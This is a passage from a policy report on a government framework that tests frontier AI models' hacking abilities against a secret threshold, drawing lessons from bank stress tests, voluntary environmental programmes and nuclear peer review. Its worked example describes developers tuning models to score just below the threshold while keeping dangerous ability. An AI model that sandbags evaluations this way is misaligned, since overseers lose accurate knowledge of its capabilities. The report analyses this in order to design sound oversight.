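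The director can also simply make mistakes. Liu describes two: designating a harmless model, which loses the developer time and wastes government effort, and missing a dangerous one, which the developer then releases without the extra precautions. Developers have a reason to complain when a harmless model is designated, though they can't do it well without seeing the evidence. Only an independent expert is likely to catch a missed dangerous model, because its developer has no reason to complain.

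Bank regulation has a similar problem. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders can't verify the accuracy of regulators' models because regulators keep the details confidential. He uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show that inaccurate and opaque models could cause a costly misuse of banks' resources.

### Secrecy in bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), uses the results to decide how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) the largest banks need. The Fed uses models to estimate the losses on each kind of loan, and for years it kept many of the models' details secret.

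*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses whether a regulator should reveal the models it uses to stress-test banks. In the paper's theory, banks game a model they can see, but if the model is secret, they may invest too little in projects that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test.

Suppose a bank could make a set of useful but unusual loans to small firms. It would earn $10m if its portfolio then passed the test and lose $30m if it failed. The model used in the test is secret, and the bank puts the chance of failing at 30%. On average it would lose $2m, so it doesn't lend. If the bank could see the model and found that the loans would pass, it would make them. But it might also notice that the model underestimates losses on office buildings, and buy as many office buildings as it could.

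Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can solve the underinvestment problem by making the test easier, without revealing anything. If an easier test cut the chance of failing to 20%, the bank would expect to gain $2m and would make the loans. But an easier test also passes some portfolios that should fail. They find that some disclosure can still be worthwhile, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. The regulator can use a cutoff rule, revealing its model on one side of a line and keeping it secret on the other.

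For an AI developer, the equivalent of the useful loans might be a model's skill at finding flaws for defenders. A developer that feared designation might hold this skill back. Making the test easier would mean raising the threshold, which would let more models with strong hacking abilities escape review. One missed model could do a lot of damage, so this doesn't seem to be the case in which shortfalls do little harm, and the theory gives less support to disclosure. However, AI developers can refuse the test, unlike the large banks. Fear of a secret test, which makes a bank more cautious, could therefore make a developer stay out, and the test would then have no deterrent effect.

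### What the Federal Reserve did

The Fed has kept only part of its stress tests secret. In the first test after the 2008 crisis and those that followed, it published the imagined recession, the basic method and each bank's results, Governor Michael Barr said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025). Until 2018 it described its models only in broad terms. From 2019 it gave more detail on certain equations and important variables, and showed the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios, according to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020). It still didn't reveal the models in full.

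The banks wanted more and sued in 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed opening the Fed's models and scenarios to public comment. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bankers' association publication, she said the programme had always suffered from limited transparency, results that swung too much from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. AI developers could make the same complaints today about the framework's limited transparency and lack of a meaningful appeals process.

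Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that disclosure would make the test weaker and less credible, partly because banks would game it and partly because the Fed would choose less cautious models. In a speech, he compared full transparency to handing out an exam in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. He also worried that models open to public comment would become hard to change.

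Something like this happened in the first year. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the Fed generally used its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments. The Board also kept the banks' existing capital buffers instead of updating them with the 2026 results. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented and said the comment process was making the tests stagnate, as he had warned. One slow year may just be a temporary effect of changing the system. But a similar delay would be more serious for AI, because a year-old test of hacking ability may be badly out of date.

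Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. They largely follow the 2025 proposals. The Fed will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models, and it has settled the models for the 2027 test. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results, as TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on the total. Barr again voted against them. Two weeks before the vote, Bowman said the new process would reveal equations, variables and other details that the Fed had long kept from the banks, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress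 test coming soon*.

Nobody yet knows whether banks will game the published models, because the 2027 test will be the first under the new rules. The Fed's experience also doesn't establish whether secrecy drives participants away, since large banks had to take part throughout. It does show that a regulator can run a secret test for years and still face a determined campaign to make it public. Banks could challenge their compulsory test in court, but the AI test is voluntary and the order gives developers no enforceable rights, so an unhappy developer is more likely to complain privately, hand over less or leave.

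### A worked example of a hidden threshold

The following numbers are invented. A developer's model scores 60 on the government's benchmark. The developer knows the score but not the threshold, which it believes is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90. The director will designate the model if the threshold is 60 or lower. The range from 50 to 60 covers 10 of the 40 possible points, so the chance of designation is 25%. If designation causes a 30-day delay, the expected delay is 7.5 days.

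Now suppose the government publishes the threshold, which is 62. The developer knows that its model isn't covered, so the expected delay falls to zero.

A second developer has a model that scores 64. With the threshold published, it faces a certain delay of 30 days, but it can avoid this by tuning the model down to 61. With the threshold hidden, the same tuning achieves much less:

| Model's score | Expected delay if the threshold is hidden | Delay if the threshold is published as 62 |
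|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.5 days | 0 days |
| 61 (tuned down from 64) | 8.25 days | 0 days |
| 64 | 10.5 days | 30 days |

Tuning saves 30 days if the developer knows the threshold and 2.25 days if it doesn't. If tuning would make the product worse by an amount worth five days of sales, the developer does it only when the threshold is public. Hiding the threshold therefore prevents gaming by the second developer, but it creates uncertainty for the first developer, whose model was never covered. The average wait of 7.5 days understates the first developer's problem, because that developer will wait either 30 days or not at all and has to prepare for both.

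Whether tuning a model to score lower is bad depends on whether it also makes the model worse at hacking. If the second developer's tuning really did that, the government has got some of what it wanted without a review. If the model fails only the test's own tasks and can still break into a hospital's network, the government has learned nothing and the danger remains. A developer can arrange the second outcome much more easily if it has the tasks. If the tasks are secret, the surest way to lower the score is to lower the ability. This suggests that a government could publish the threshold and keep most of the protection against gaming if it guards the tasks well. It would lose some, because a developer could guess what the tasks look like, or train the model to refuse hacking requests in a way that a skilled attacker could undo.

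The order already offers a partial solution, since a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. A quick answer would remove the uncertainty without publishing anything. But each answer also reveals something about the threshold. If the first developer learns that a score of 60 isn't covered, the threshold must lie between 60 and 90. The developer would then lower its estimate of the chance that a later model scoring 70 will be designated from 50% to 33%. A company that submits many models will gradually work out roughly where the threshold is, at least until the agencies move it, while a newcomer will still be guessing. Over time, the large developers, which have the most resources to game the threshold, will therefore know the most about it.

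The example also assumes that the developer knows its score. Officials can withhold the score too, which makes the developer's guess about designation even rougher. In August the White House wouldn't disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

### Have developers stayed away?

Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists warns that secrecy could reduce participation in the framework. If developers can't examine the tests, the reputation or good relations they gain by joining may not be worth the time and staff, and they "may choose not to participate". The framework fails if the government can't evaluate the models that worry it most. The memo's wording is cautious, and it gives no example of a developer that stayed out because of secrecy.

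Early signs suggest that a secret benchmark doesn't necessarily keep a leading developer away. Tillipman reports that within days of the order's signing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order struck the right balance. Anthropic called the order an important step, which falls short of a promise to take part. By early September OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and Altman described the review as "productive", according to CBS News.

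But this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't make developers less willing to take part. OpenAI made its promise in June, when the agencies still had two months to write the benchmark, so it can't have been reacting to the contents. The largest developers also commented on a draft of the framework and may know much more than the public does. Tillipman gives other reasons for their enthusiasm, including the wish to avoid a mandatory regime and to sell to the federal government. A company with such reasons might join even if it dislikes the secrecy. To see the effect of secrecy, we would have to know whether the same company would have joined sooner, or shared more, under a public standard.

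The absence of known refusals is also limited evidence that secrecy doesn't deter developers, because neither a developer that declined nor the government would have to announce the refusal. If secrecy does deter companies, it is more likely to deter smaller or newer ones, which have fewer contacts in Washington and less idea of what the test involves. It might also lead companies to take part but withhold the versions of their models that testers would learn most from. Neither effect would show up in a list of companies that had agreed to join.

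The FAS prediction is therefore wrong if it means that secrecy will keep every major developer out. The weaker reading, that secrecy will make some developers less willing to take part, has not been tested.

### Outside assessors or a public standard

Liu's remedy is to keep the benchmark secret and let somebody outside the agencies apply it. The United States has federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which universities and non-profit organisations usually run for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers can't become their funders. The centres that Liu names already handle classified research.

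Under the proposal, the agencies would write the benchmark as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a suitable centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment and keep full logs. It would then send a classified report, which could find for each standard that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision. The government already buys cloud services this way. Independent assessors examine a service's security, and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

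Liu roughly estimates that the system would cost $30m to $75m in its first year and $20m to $50m a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations annually. Once it is running, each evaluation would cost between $0.7m and $3.3m. That is a lot compared with CAISSI's $10m budget, but not compared with the $5m that a single day's delay cost the developer in the earlier hypothetical example. Time may be the larger difficulty, because Liu concedes that adding another organisation would slow coordination, and the whole review has to fit into 30 days.

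The centres would be independent of developers, but less so of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the centres, so they might hesitate to tell the department that the NSA's benchmark is poor. According to the memo, the centres are not perfectly insulated but would still be an improvement on an agency that checks its own work. That seems right about errors, since a second team with its own logs could find a faulty test or notice that two similar models had been treated differently. But developers would still have to trust what they couldn't see, and would still be unable to plan.

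Tillipman instead wants a public standard and a common testing methodology. Test items would remain secret, and details of threats would go in a classified annex. The standard should be clear enough for developers, their competitors, Congress and the courts to understand what designation means. CAISSI, which has tested frontier models since 2024, would be responsible for the public part, and the NSA would supply the threat information without controlling the designation. Several accredited outside assessors would do the testing, so that no single institution held every unreleased model.

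The two proposals differ most over the threshold:

| | Federation of American Scientists | Tillipman |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Secret | Secret |
| **Scoring** | Secret, but outside testers apply it | Public methodology, secret details |
| **Threshold** | Secret | Public standard, classified threat details |
| **Assessors** | Federally funded research centres | Accredited outside assessors |
| **Final decision** | NSA director | Moved away from sole NSA control |
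| **Contesting a decision** | No new route | A meaningful route, with no procedure spelled out |

Export controls offer some support for Tillipman's approach. De Mooy notes that the government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer hardware performance, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing those methods. But a developer can't measure hacking ability on a scale whose tasks are secret as easily as it can count the bits in an encryption key. The Fed's 2019 compromise, in which it showed what its models did to hypothetical loan portfolios, suggests a way to address this. The government could publish some retired or specially written tasks and explain how it scores them, so that developers could estimate their own scores without seeing the real test.

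Tillipman's choice of CAISSI looks harder to defend now than when she made it in June. She acknowledged at the time that the centre lacked money and a firm legal basis, and that officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. In November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it still wasn't publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A public standard needs a body that is free to publish it and to admit mistakes. Liu rejects CAISSI because it may be too small to finish enough evaluations within 30 days.

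The public standard would probably do more to encourage participation than outside assessors would. It would let a developer predict whether the government will ask for its model, which removes much of the cost in the worked example. Outside assessors would mainly give developers more confidence in a decision once they had joined. They would be easier to introduce than the standard, since the contracts already exist and the NSA director would give up no authority, and the government could do both. But neither proposal sets out the appeal that De Mooy asks for, so a developer that thought the director had made a mistake would still have no specific place to challenge the decision.

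## Statistical studies of older voluntary programmes

Since the late 1980s, governments and trade associations have set up hundreds of voluntary programmes to reduce pollution and energy use. Large American factories have to report their toxic emissions every year whether or not they join one, so economists can check whether members do better than non-members. These studies test the theories about threats and benefits on real companies. They also show how easily a programme can look successful. An early study of the best-known programme found that it had worked, but a later researcher reversed the result for the chemical industry by leaving two chemicals out of the data.

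### Why a simple comparison misleads

Selection bias can make a voluntary programme look more effective than it was. Suppose members of a programme cut their pollution by 30% while outsiders cut theirs by 20%, and the agency in charge credits the programme with the 10-point difference. Before the programme began, one in five outsiders were in the same industries as the members, about as large and cutting pollution at the same rate. These outsiders went on to cut pollution by 28%, while the others cut it by 18%. The fair comparison is between the members and the similar outsiders, so the programme achieved a reduction of 2 percentage points and the other 8 are selection bias.

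The bias can also make a programme look less effective than it is. If the dirtiest firms join for some protection from criticism, members will look bad even when the programme helps them. Researchers therefore can't get a fair estimate just by lowering the members' results by a few points.

The cleanest way to measure a programme's effect would be to choose participants by lottery. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) explain in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that if chance decides which firms take part, participants and non-participants are otherwise alike, so any difference between them comes from the programme. Agencies rarely assign firms randomly, so researchers have to use substitutes.

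One is matching, in which a researcher pairs each member with an outsider similar in, for example, size, industry and location. A common version, propensity score matching, estimates how likely each firm was to join, then pairs members with outsiders that were about as likely to join. Matching only deals with differences that the researcher can see, so the bias remains if, for example, members have keener managers and no database records this.

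Another method is to find an instrument, something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its pollution. Morgenstern and colleagues give the example of an agency that marketed its programme harder in some years than in others. Suppose officials pick 100 plants at random and visit them to promote the programme, and leave another 100 alone. Fifty of the visited plants join, compared with ten of the rest. The visited plants cut pollution by 22% on average and the others by 20%. The visits therefore raised membership by 40 plants per hundred and the average cut by 2 percentage points, so joining increased the cut by about 5 points on average at the plants that joined because of a visit. This estimate would be wrong if the officials also taught the plants how to pollute less, because the visits could then reduce pollution even at plants that didn't join.

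The third substitute is a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Suppose members' yearly cuts rise from 5% to 8% after the programme begins, while outsiders' rise from 4% to 6%. Members' cuts rose by 3 percentage points and outsiders' by 2, so the programme's estimated effect is 1 point. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, including keenness, but it assumes that both groups' cuts would have risen equally without the programme.

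All three methods need data that members can't skew in their own favour. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite evidence that companies that voluntarily report greenhouse gas cuts to the US government bias their figures, and that the reported cuts may be no more than greenwash. Like most of the other researchers who study toxic pollution, they instead use the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database begun in 1987 to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions.

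### 33/50

The EPA launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. The agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It measured both cuts from 1988, so reductions made in the three years before the programme began counted towards its goals. More than 1,200 firms joined, according to Innes and Sam. Releases fell by well over the target percentages.

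Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied companies in the US chemical industry. They modelled the decision to join and the later releases together to correct for unseen traits that influenced both. They found that the programme significantly reduced toxic releases, and that companies joined for public recognition and to avoid possible legal liabilities and the cost of mandatory rules, much as the theory predicts. Morgenstern and colleagues say this study is probably "the gold standard in the field".

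Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found that the programme's effect on emissions varied by industry. In the chemical industry, which had the most participants, participation was associated with lower emissions, but with higher emissions once she excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law.

It may seem odd that a law covering everybody could distort a comparison between members and outsiders. It can if members used more of the banned chemicals to begin with. In this invented example, a law removes a banned chemical entirely and the programme does no good at all:

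| | Banned chemical, before → after | Other chemicals, before → after | Change in total | Change without the banned chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Member** | 60 → 0 tonnes | 40 → 44 tonnes | −56% | +10% |
| **Outsider** | 20 → 0 tonnes | 80 → 80 tonnes | −20% | 0% |

The member appears to have beaten the outsider by 36 points, but its only voluntary change was to release more. A sophisticated model of who joins would not fix this, because the researcher is counting the wrong thing as an achievement of the programme.

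According to Innes and Sam, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argue in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* that the effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time. If emissions were falling every year anyway, a study that ignores the trend overstates the programme's effect.

Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used records of which individual plants took part to study releases of the 17 chemicals from 1988 to 1995. They found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect was weaker when they used records of which companies had joined, which makes sense if a company can join and then change only some of its plants. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* offers a plausible mechanism. After correcting for the choice to join, it found that members were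 38% more likely than non-members to adopt practices that prevent pollution, such as substituting less toxic materials.

Innes and Sam also found that pollution fell, and that the EPA rewarded participating companies with lighter scrutiny. Morgenstern and colleagues, describing a 2005 paper by Innes and Sam, date the drop in inspections to 1993 to 1995. Since the agency had promised neutral enforcement, companies either didn't believe the promise or got a reward they didn't expect.

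After studying good public data for more than a decade, researchers still disagreed about whether 33/50 had any additional effect. The plant-level results make a modest effect more likely than none. The total fall in releases is very weak evidence of an additional effect, though the EPA could easily have presented it as proof of success.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, has a worse record. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, when public opinion of chemical companies was poor and getting worse. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices.

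The codes required companies to follow certain practices but did not set the results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose the amount, and it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but never had, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

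King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill a company must report in an emergency, because the federal database includes both chemical weapons and food colouring, and adding up pounds would have treated them alike. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then calculated what each plant would normally emit given its size and type of product, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

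Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students in New York whether they recognised its name or brands.) Members also polluted more than similar firms and came from more polluting parts of the industry, and companies like these have the most to gain from looking responsible.

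Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, though this method is imprecise when few firms join or leave. They were therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

Their before-and-after comparison is more striking. With size and other characteristics held constant, outsiders' yearly improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so the association could have claimed success if members and outsiders had not been compared separately.

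There are other explanations. Members may have reported more carefully than outsiders, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and they may have improved in ways that emissions don't show, such as preventing accidents. The statistical models also explained only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have drawn critics' attention to firms that hadn't joined, and so pushed them to clean up. In that case, comparing members with outsiders understates the programme's effect on the industry.

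King and Lenox think that some companies used membership as a smokescreen. When every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one, and the careless one can relax. They suggest that only "informed outsiders" with the power to impose sanctions can prevent this. When they wrote, the association was moving towards checks by third parties. King later credited their research with helping the programme to improve, citing a federal report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

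### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes management systems rather than levels of pollution. The main difference is that an outside auditor must certify the plant.

In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared plants with and without ISO 14001 certification among more than 3,000 that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more, and the result held when they added further controls. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations among about 3,700 US plants. The "weak sword" in the first title is the standard's monitoring and sanctions, which they consider feeble. If they are right, even a fairly weak outside check can achieve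 something that self-assessment in the chemical industry did not.

But other researchers have not consistently found the same. A draft by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, lists seven studies that found either no significant evidence of an effect or no relationship. It suggests that results may differ because plants use the standard differently. A heavily polluting plant might seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and get fewer inspections, and then do little, while a plant with moderate pollution might use the standard as intended. The average effect across both kinds of plant could be positive, negative or close to zero.

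Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) used data from American makers of transport equipment in the published version of *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*. They used an instrumental variable and allowed the effect to differ between plants with high and low emissions. They concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective way for a government to reduce toxic releases from large firms, which is a much narrower claim than saying the standard works.

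### Climate programmes

Morgenstern and colleagues studied two federal programmes that asked companies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Climate Wise, which the EPA ran from 1993 until about 2000, asked each firm to estimate its emissions, choose ways to cut them from a checklist or elsewhere, and report its progress. In return, the firm got free advice and public recognition. The Energy Department's programme, known as 1605(b) after the section of the law that created it, simply let organisations report their cuts.

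The researchers had unusually good data because the Census Bureau gave them access to confidential records on individual factories. They linked 377 of Climate Wise's 671 participants to records for 2,311 plants, and 83 of the 383 participants in 1605(b) to records for another 1,791. Climate Wise plants were much larger than average, so the average American factory was a poor comparison. But they made up only about 1% of the database, which left many other plants to choose from. To compare participants with non-participants, the researchers used both matching and a model of the decision to join.

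They measured spending on fuel and electricity, since factories cause much of their greenhouse gas emissions by using energy. A later version of the paper, *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* (2008), gives these results:

| | Climate Wise | 1605(b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fuel costs** | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| **Electricity costs** | Up 3% to 5%, gone after two years | Down 4% to 8%, for at least three years |

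Overall, they estimate that the effect of either programme was no more than 10% and probably less than 5%. The rise in electricity costs might not be a sign of failure, because a factory that replaces a gas boiler with an electric one emits less on site but buys more power. Energy spending also doesn't reflect cuts in other gases, and some of Climate Wise's largest reductions reportedly came from nitrous oxide at chemical plants.

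The official record of 1605(b) looks far better than this. Reported cuts in direct emissions grew from 63 million tonnes in 1994 to 277 million in 2004. But participants could choose their own baseline, including an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. Morgenstern and colleagues describe two studies of electricity companies. Lyon and Kim found that taking part in 1605(b) had no measurable effect on companies' carbon emissions per unit of output. The other study, of the 50 largest electricity companies east of the Rocky Mountains, found no effect from the Climate Challenge programme. The companies that the study's model predicted would promise the most cut their emissions less than the others.

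Programmes abroad did somewhat better. Morgenstern and Pizer edited a book of seven case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, which they summarise in *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, published in Resources. They report effects from zero to 28%, with the highest from the 33/50 programme. The energy programmes all had effects below 10%, typically close to 5%.

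The German cement industry's pledge is an example of an easy promise. German industry promised in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels, and had met most of its commitments by 2000. But cement makers improved efficiency at about the same yearly rate under the pledge as in the two decades before it. In Denmark, by contrast, energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement got back nearly all of a new energy tax. In return, they had to complete verified energy audits and make every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough, or repay the whole rebate. Studies of the Danish agreements found cuts of 2% to 8%, though the higher figure came from a small number of firms.

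### Which features go with a real effect

Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported that Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies from 1999 to 2007 and found disappointing results. Darnall said that some companies took credit for belonging to a programme without keeping to its goals. She also blamed weak goals, because a company can meet every requirement of an undemanding programme and still do less than a non-member that sets itself a harder target.

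It would help to know which designs avoid these problems. Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, reviewed the research and stressed how much the structure of such programmes varies. But most researchers study one programme at a time, and *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), which pools 103 studies of 23 programmes, gives this as one reason why the research is inconclusive. Someone who studies only Responsible Care can't say what would have happened with an outside auditor. Comparing the programmes gives a rough idea:

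| Programme | Who checked | Penalty for doing little | Estimated additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Members themselves | None in practice | None, or slower progress |
| Climate Wise | Members reported to the EPA | No formal penalty | Close to zero |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Weak | Positive in some studies, none in others |
| Danish agreements | Verified energy audits | Repay the tax rebate | 2% to 8% |
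| 33/50 | Legally required emissions reports | None | Disputed: from 28% to worse than nothing |

The evidence for outside audits is reasonably good. The clearest comes from the contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001, since both dealt mainly with management systems. In a summary for the Tuck School, King also lists impartial evaluation as a necessary feature of effective programmes, and notes that the more successful ones often use third parties. The mixed results for ISO 14001 suggest that an audit isn't enough if it only checks that a company has the right procedures.

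The evidence for sanctions is limited. Denmark's programme, which threatened to take back the rebate, had one of the larger effects among the energy programmes. But Morgenstern and Pizer found only a small difference in effect between programmes with strong and weak incentives. Strong incentives mostly persuaded more companies to join, and in some programmes nearly all did. Higher participation can still greatly increase a programme's total effect. If a programme cuts its members' emissions by 5%, the industry's emissions fall by 1% when members account for a fifth of them, and by 4.5% when members account for nine-tenths.

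Published results seem to prompt companies to act, at least at first. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named major polluters before 33/50 began. The companies featured prominently immediately went to the EPA and promised to do better. But the same federal database covered the members of Responsible Care, and publication didn't make them improve faster than non-members. Few people can judge a company from raw figures on hundreds of chemicals, so the results probably have to be easy to compare as well as public.

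A credible threat of law is the hardest feature to assess. Morgenstern and colleagues report a suggestion that Climate Challenge failed because it lacked even the unspoken threat of regulation behind 33/50. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), an EPA working paper on an Ohio programme, found that participants cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act by significantly more than non-participants, and that the degree of regulatory attention seemed to matter. But a threatened law would apply to members and non-members alike, and if both cut emissions to prevent it, comparing them can understate the threat's effect. The comparison can also overstate a programme's effect if its members are the companies that the law would hit hardest.

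The size of these effects matters as much as their causes. Morgenstern and Pizer say that a 5% cut in energy use across an industry is worth having, but they find it hard to argue for voluntary programmes where a government wants major changes in behaviour.

### Why AI is harder to study

King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few are measured as closely as American chemicals. Thousands of chemical plants report their emissions every year in a standard form, and researchers can weight a pound of arsenic more heavily than a pound of alcohol. Such a study would be almost impossible in AI, because there are few frontier developers and no agreed scale for the harm that a model's hacking ability does. Scores for how well AI companies keep their pledges measure conduct, which may or may not reduce harm.

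The small number of companies is a problem even with perfect measurement. Suppose three of six developers join the framework, and all three then fix flaws faster than any of the three that stayed out. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 if joining made no difference. That is the strongest evidence six companies could provide, and it only just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance. If five join and the outsider is the slowest, that result would happen by chance one time in six. If all six join, there are no outsiders to compare them with.

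Matching fails for the same reason. Morgenstern and colleagues could search a census of factories for a similar non-member to pair with each member, but no company similar to OpenAI has stayed out. Researchers could still compare each company before and after it joined. But while a chemical plant makes much the same product from year to year, a developer's newest model may be far better at hacking than its last, so the "before" figure is soon out of date.

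Outsiders also benefit when members' models help to patch shared software, so comparing them with members would understate the framework's effect. This may have happened with Responsible Care.

An evaluation of the framework can learn from the mistakes in the older studies. Gamper-Rabindran left out cuts that the law already required, and an evaluation should likewise leave out the testing that companies had already agreed to in May. The baseline should be the situation when the framework began, whereas 33/50 used a baseline from three years before it started. Developers' own counts of the problems they have fixed deserve about as much trust as the emissions cuts that companies claimed under 1605(b).

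The government could make evaluation easier by planning for it from the start. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* recommends this for schemes that certify goods as environmentally friendly. These schemes are usually evaluated afterwards, which has produced little reliable evidence. Of 37 relevant studies, only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found a benefit.

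Trusted partners are a better sample than developers because about 100 organisations have early access, which is enough for a small experiment. When there are more applicants than places, officials could choose at random who gets a model this week and who gets it next week, then compare how quickly the two groups fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some organisations would be exposed for a week longer than others, but that already happens whenever places are limited. The experiment could show whether early access leads defenders to do anything they would not otherwise have done, but not whether the framework prevents attacks.

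## Case studies of nuclear, aviation and contractor-security programmes

There are too few frontier developers for the statistical methods that economists used on chemical plants, so case studies can provide some of the missing evidence. They can't measure a programme's additional effect precisely, but they can show who joined, what participants disclosed, who saw it and what happened to those who fell short. Nuclear power, aviation and federal contracting all have programmes in which participants hand over information that could damage them, as AI developers do under the framework.

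### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. A presidential commission concluded that meeting government rules wasn't enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every US utility with a nuclear plant takes part.

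The utilities had a strong reason to care about each other's plants, since another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a transformation in nuclear safety after the accident and the surprising success of the industry's self-regulation. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and scorns the government's inspectors, writes that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

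INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other utilities. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and compare the plant with criteria the industry helped write. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, and the team tells the utility's chief executive the results at a final meeting.

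Between visits, members also send INPO performance data every month and report unusual events, the most urgent within six business days. INPO works out the lessons and sends them to all members. Plants must carry out the recommendations in its two most serious kinds of report, and inspectors check on later visits whether they have.

All of this is confidential, but "confidential" means something different for each audience:

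- The utility sees its own full report and score.
- Other members see the lessons from its accidents and breakdowns, but not the details of its inspection.
- Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor, gets copies of the reports, and the results affect premiums.
- The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read the reports under rules from 1990, but couldn't copy them, keep them or use them as a basis for regulatory action.
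- The public sees nothing.

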